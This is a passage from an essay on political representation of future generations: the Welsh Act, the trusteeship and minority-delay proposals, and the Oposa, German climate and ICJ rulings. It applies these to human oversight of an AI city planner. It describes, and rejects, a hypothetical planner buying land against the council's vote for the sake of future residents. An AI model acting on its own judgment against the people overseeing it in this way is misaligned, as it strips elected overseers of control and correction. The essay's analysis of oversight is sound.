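Most of the people the Act is meant to help have not been born, so even a good comparison needs something that can be measured within a few years. Spending on prevention would be a reasonable choice, but Brousseau-Navarro told the committee that no public body except the Welsh Government in 2017 had been able to say how much it spent on prevention. Her office has only recently begun to work out a starting figure, and without one nobody can show that the Act increased this spending.

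The costs are uncertain too, because the time that public bodies spend on compliance could cost much more than the commissioner's office. The Vale of Glamorgan Council says that the local boards that coordinate public services spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan. The office's budget alone seems easy to justify. If the commissioner improved the use of just 0.01% of Wales's public spending, the gain would be about £3 million a year, nearly twice that budget.

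The previous Welsh Government had begun to design an evaluation that would probably take several years, but warned that a new minister might not want it. If the new government goes ahead with the evaluation and extends the Act to more bodies, it could add them in stages, in random order. For a few years, the bodies still waiting would serve as a comparison group, which no future-generations office has yet had.

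## Who may speak for future people, and who should check an AI planner that does?

A city can appoint a councillor, a commissioner or an AI planner to speak for people in 2126, but those people cannot choose or dismiss their representative as voters can. Political theorists call voters' choice of a representative *authorisation*, and the power to dismiss one at the next election is the main form of *accountability*. Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing Future Generations* that by the time some future people exist, their representatives will be gone.

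Extending the vote has helped many excluded groups, but it cannot help people who have not been born, who will still have to live with today's laws. Their exclusion conflicts with the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose life a binding decision seriously affects should take part in making it or have a representative who does. In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) uses this principle as a guide to reform.

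Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future, elected by people alive today. Andrew Dobson suggested letting members of environmental groups elect them, which would give those members two votes each and everyone else one. Ekeli once proposed giving every citizen a second vote, to fill perhaps 5% of the seats. That keeps votes equal, but people might use the second vote as selfishly as the first.

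### Protecting the power to decide

Thompson's alternative is *democratic trusteeship*, in which present people look after the democratic process for later citizens. Present people should make sure that later citizens can still make informed decisions together and control their government. In the weaker version, later citizens should have at least as much of this power as people have now. In the stronger version, they should have as much as possible, up to the point where present people start to lose control of their own decisions.

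A trustee of this kind does not need to know what later people will want. She also avoids the non-identity problem, because she protects the powers of whoever turns out to be a citizen. Suppose the coastal city pays for its sea wall by letting a company run the wall for 99 years, under a contract with a cancellation penalty that no later council could afford. The trustee could object without knowing whether people in 2100 will like the company.

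She would have little to say about Defend and Relocate, since both could leave the city with a working council. She might also ignore a slow loss of groundwater until it threatened the city's institutions. Thompson limits the role because nobody can be sure of later people's wider needs. But he also thinks it is safe to assume that they will not want foul air or toxic chemicals, so a city could reasonably protect some basic needs as well.

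The trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. Thompson cites an assembly in British Columbia whose members, chosen more or less at random, became very competent on electoral reform. He suggests that trustees could temporarily stop an action that would seriously damage the democratic process, with independent judges able to review that decision. He thinks the trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much, which is consistent with how briefly the strongest offices for future generations lasted.

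### Letting a minority delay a law

Ekeli would give elected politicians the power to delay bills. If at least one-third of legislators believed that a bill could seriously harm later generations, they could postpone its final passage until after the next election or demand a referendum, to be held one to two years later.

The minority would have to make a plausible case that the bill could cause serious harm. The burden of proof would then shift to the bill's supporters, and a constitutional court would settle disputes. Ekeli (2016) stresses that these legislators, unlike Dobson's special representatives, would answer to the whole electorate at ordinary elections.

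One objection is that the power overrides living voters, because the majority they chose cannot pass its law on time. Ekeli replies that the minority can delay the majority but cannot stop it. The majority would also have a reason to consult the minority early, to avoid a delay.

Another objection is that anyone can claim future people's support. A party that dislikes a bill for ordinary reasons could say it was defending people in 2126. Ekeli answers that the party would have to make its case in public, that the court could reject it, and that voters could punish obvious abuse. He admits that nobody can say how common abuse would be. The court is probably the best of these safeguards, because voters may not notice when a party hides its real reasons well.

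Sincere people will also disagree. A majority might support nuclear power to limit warming, while a minority opposes it because of its risks to later generations. Ekeli's rule gives both sides more time to produce evidence, though it does not settle who is right.

More seriously, delay favours doing nothing, which for the coastal city means Patch. A third of the councillors might delay the sea wall to save a salt marsh, and the city could flood before the next election. Tremmel (2021) argues in *The Four-Branches Model of Government* that offices for future generations should be able to initiate laws but not delay or prevent them. The power to initiate laws would help with an overdue wall, but it would not stop a council from selling the land it needs to raise the wall later. A city might want powers both to initiate and to delay, with urgent repairs exempt from delay.

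### Claims to speak for the future

The political theorist Michael Saward describes representation as a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts or rejects. On this view, a campaigner can claim to speak for future people without being elected, and so can an oil company or the developers of an AI planner.

People alive now judge claims about what future people would want, and residents of the coastal city may accept that people in 2126 would choose Patch because that claim suits the residents themselves. Hyams (2022) proposes criteria for selecting representatives whom future generations could hypothetically accept. This is a better test than popularity among people alive now, although they still have to apply it.

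Engineers can check a speaker's claims about drinking water but not her claims about what future people would prefer, and the same is true of an imaginary resident of 2126. An audience can also ask whether the speaker stands to gain. If a company that builds sea walls says future people want a higher wall, the council should get a second opinion.

### What the courts have protected

Courts can restrain a government that neglects the future, but only if somebody has *standing*, the right to bring a case. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children asked the Philippine courts to cancel logging licences. They sued for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations not yet born. The Supreme Court held that they could sue for all three, relying on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on each generation's responsibility to the next.

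The Philippine court went further than the other courts discussed here in recognising unborn people. But the children could have sued on their own behalf, so the case did not depend on anyone unborn. The ruling only allowed the children's lawsuit to continue and did not cancel any licences.

Germany's constitutional court took a stricter view of standing in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. The complainants, some of them children, challenged a law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but included too little about the years after that. The court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but no individual can enforce that duty as their own right. The court also refused standing to two environmental associations that wanted to act as "advocates of nature".

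The complainants living in Germany won part of their case because their own future freedom was at risk. If the country used up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, it might later have to impose drastic limits on travel, work and much of daily life. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the emissions reductions for after 2030.

The German ruling directly protected living people, especially the young. Unborn people may benefit too, because a slower rise in temperature will help whoever is born later. But a lawsuit like this works only if the harm will begin within the lifetime of somebody who can sue. If a sea wall is likely to fail in 2150, no living resident could claim that the failure would restrict her own freedom.

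In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, answered questions from the UN General Assembly about what legal duties states have over the climate and what follows if they cause serious harm. The questions, which ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reproduces, explicitly mention people of "present and future generations". The court found that states have binding duties to protect the climate and that breaking them can lead to reparations. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes that the opinion itself is not binding.

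In the text published by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice calls the relevance of intergenerational equity to climate duties "undisputable", but treats intergenerational equity as a principle for interpreting other law. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, objects that the court did not recognise future generations as holders of rights. The court asked states only to pay "due regard" to future generations' interests and to the long-term effects of state conduct. Lalonde helped to bring evidence before the court for a campaign on future generations' rights, so the disappointment is understandable, but the description of the legal gap seems accurate.

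The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations takes a more favourable view in *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025), arguing that the court turned a moral idea into legal duties of prevention, care and cooperation. Unborn people could benefit greatly if states carry out those duties, but the opinion gives them no separate protection. A state or person alive today would have to enforce the duties.

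### Three ways to check an AI planner

A city could try to protect future people from an AI planner's mistakes in three ways. It could write their interests into the planner's objective, appoint a separate advocate to challenge its plans, or let a human oversight body delay or reject them.

| Arrangement | Who can detect an error | Who can correct it | What happens after capture |
|---|---|---|---|
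| Interests in the objective | Developers and anyone else who can inspect and rerun the planner | Whoever controls its settings | The planner serves whoever controls the objective, and there is no separate advocate to object |
| Separate advocate | The advocate, if it has the data and is independent | The council or the planner's operators, if they accept the challenge | Bad plans go unchallenged, or the advocate presents someone else's interests as those of future people |
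| Human body with power to delay or reject | Its members, with help from experts | The body can stop a plan, but planners must produce a better one | Bad plans pass or good plans stall |

A planner needs future people's interests in its objective, or it will have no reason to look for plans that serve them. But including their interests does not protect them from a mistake in the objective. If a programmer forgets to match the discount factor to the length of the planner's time steps, nobody can detect the error from the score, because the score is calculated with the wrong discount factor.

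A separate advocate could notice that Patch leaves half as many later residents as Defend and ask why the planner chose it. An AI advocate could test far more plans than a human could, but if it used the same data and underlying model as the planner, it might make the same mistakes. It might also reflect the company that built it, a worry Low and Duys have about AI delegates. A human advocate would be slower, but more likely to question an assumption that the planner and the AI advocate shared.

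The choice of advocate matters as much as the advocate's skill. Thompson wants appointment rules that keep out people who favour the present. Ekeli criticises Tine Stein's proposal for an ecological council elected by parliament, because the council would probably split into the same party blocs. He adds that the more power such a council had, the harder parties would try to fill it with supporters. For the same reason, the company that sells a city its AI planner should not supply the advocate, and the department that wants a plan approved should not choose the advocate.

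Only the human council can stop a plan when both the planner and the advocate are wrong. But busy councillors may approve whatever the system recommends, or reject a good plan because it is unpopular. The three arrangements therefore work better together. The advocate could make the council reconsider a plan, the council could decide, and a court could check whether the council had followed the rules. Anyone trying to push through a harmful plan would then have to influence several bodies instead of one.

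### Why living people should keep control

Suppose an AI planner recommends Relocate and the council votes for Patch. It would be a mistake for the planner to start buying land on the higher ground anyway, even if Relocate is the better plan and even if the planner's developers argue that it serves 2 million later residents who have no vote.

Future people have not authorised the planner. It or its designers have inferred that it serves them, using data and moral assumptions chosen by people alive today. If those assumptions are wrong, only living people can correct them in time, so a planner beyond their control would have no check.

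Anyone who speaks for enough future people can also justify almost any sacrifice. A planner that added up welfare without discounting would prefer the crowded city of 100 million barely good lives to any of the three plans, even if creating it reduced every present resident's welfare to zero. Thompson thinks democracy's attention to the living is partly a virtue, because it makes governments less likely to sacrifice a whole generation to a distant goal.

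Thompson's trustees and Ekeli's minority could challenge decisions but not impose their own. The German court ruled that parliament itself must set the total emissions allowed for certain periods, and could not just approve the government's figures, because the judges wanted the decision to go through the public process of making a law. If even an elected government cannot settle such a question by itself, it is hard to see why an AI planner should be allowed to.

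The opposing worry is that living people will favour themselves. Thompson gives several reasons to expect this. People prefer benefits they can have soon, voters judge laws by the effects on their own lives, and politicians want results before they leave office. Older voters also have a lot of influence. The German court also warned that election cycles make politics less responsive to long-term problems. If the council has the final say, it may well choose Patch, and nobody born later will be able to undo that choice.

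This is a good reason to restrain the council, but not to free the planner from its control. Living people can bind themselves in advance, as Germans did when they put environmental protection in their constitution. For example, a city could adopt a rule that lets the council reject any plan or switch off the planner at any time. The same rule would make the council wait until after the next election to take an irreversible step if the advocate shows that the step could seriously harm later people.

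The rule would fail if two councils in a row wanted to sell the land set aside for the sea wall, and future people would be harmed. It still seems better than having a planner that no longer answers to voters, because they could not replace it as they can a short-sighted council.

### What the planner should disclose

The council and the advocate cannot check a plan if they see only its final score. Thompson suggests that governments publish *posterity impact statements*, in which they would justify any harm to later citizens' democratic powers and show that no less restrictive option was available at a reasonable cost. An AI planner could publish a broader version with each recommendation. The table gives an example for a planner that adds up welfare and recommends Defend.

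| Subject | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time weighting | The discount rate, the end date and the values at which the recommendation changes | Pure time preference is 1% a year. Below about 0.7% the planner would recommend Relocate, and above about 1.25% it would recommend Patch |
| Population assumptions | How many people each plan leads to, and how the score treats extra people | Defend leads to 1 million later residents and Relocate to 2 million. Each extra good life raises the score |
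| Proxies | Whose preferences or needs the planner used in place of future people's own | Answers from residents in 2026 stand in for the housing preferences of people in 2126 |
| Irreversible steps | What later people could not undo, and the last date for changing course | Building the wall will destroy a salt marsh. The council can still choose another route until 2035 |

The advocate should be able to change these settings and rerun the planner, since a written summary could leave out the assumption that matters most. The city should also keep a public record of who changes the settings and why. Otherwise, an official who wanted Patch could raise the discount rate from 1% to 1.5% shortly before the vote and present the result as the planner's advice.
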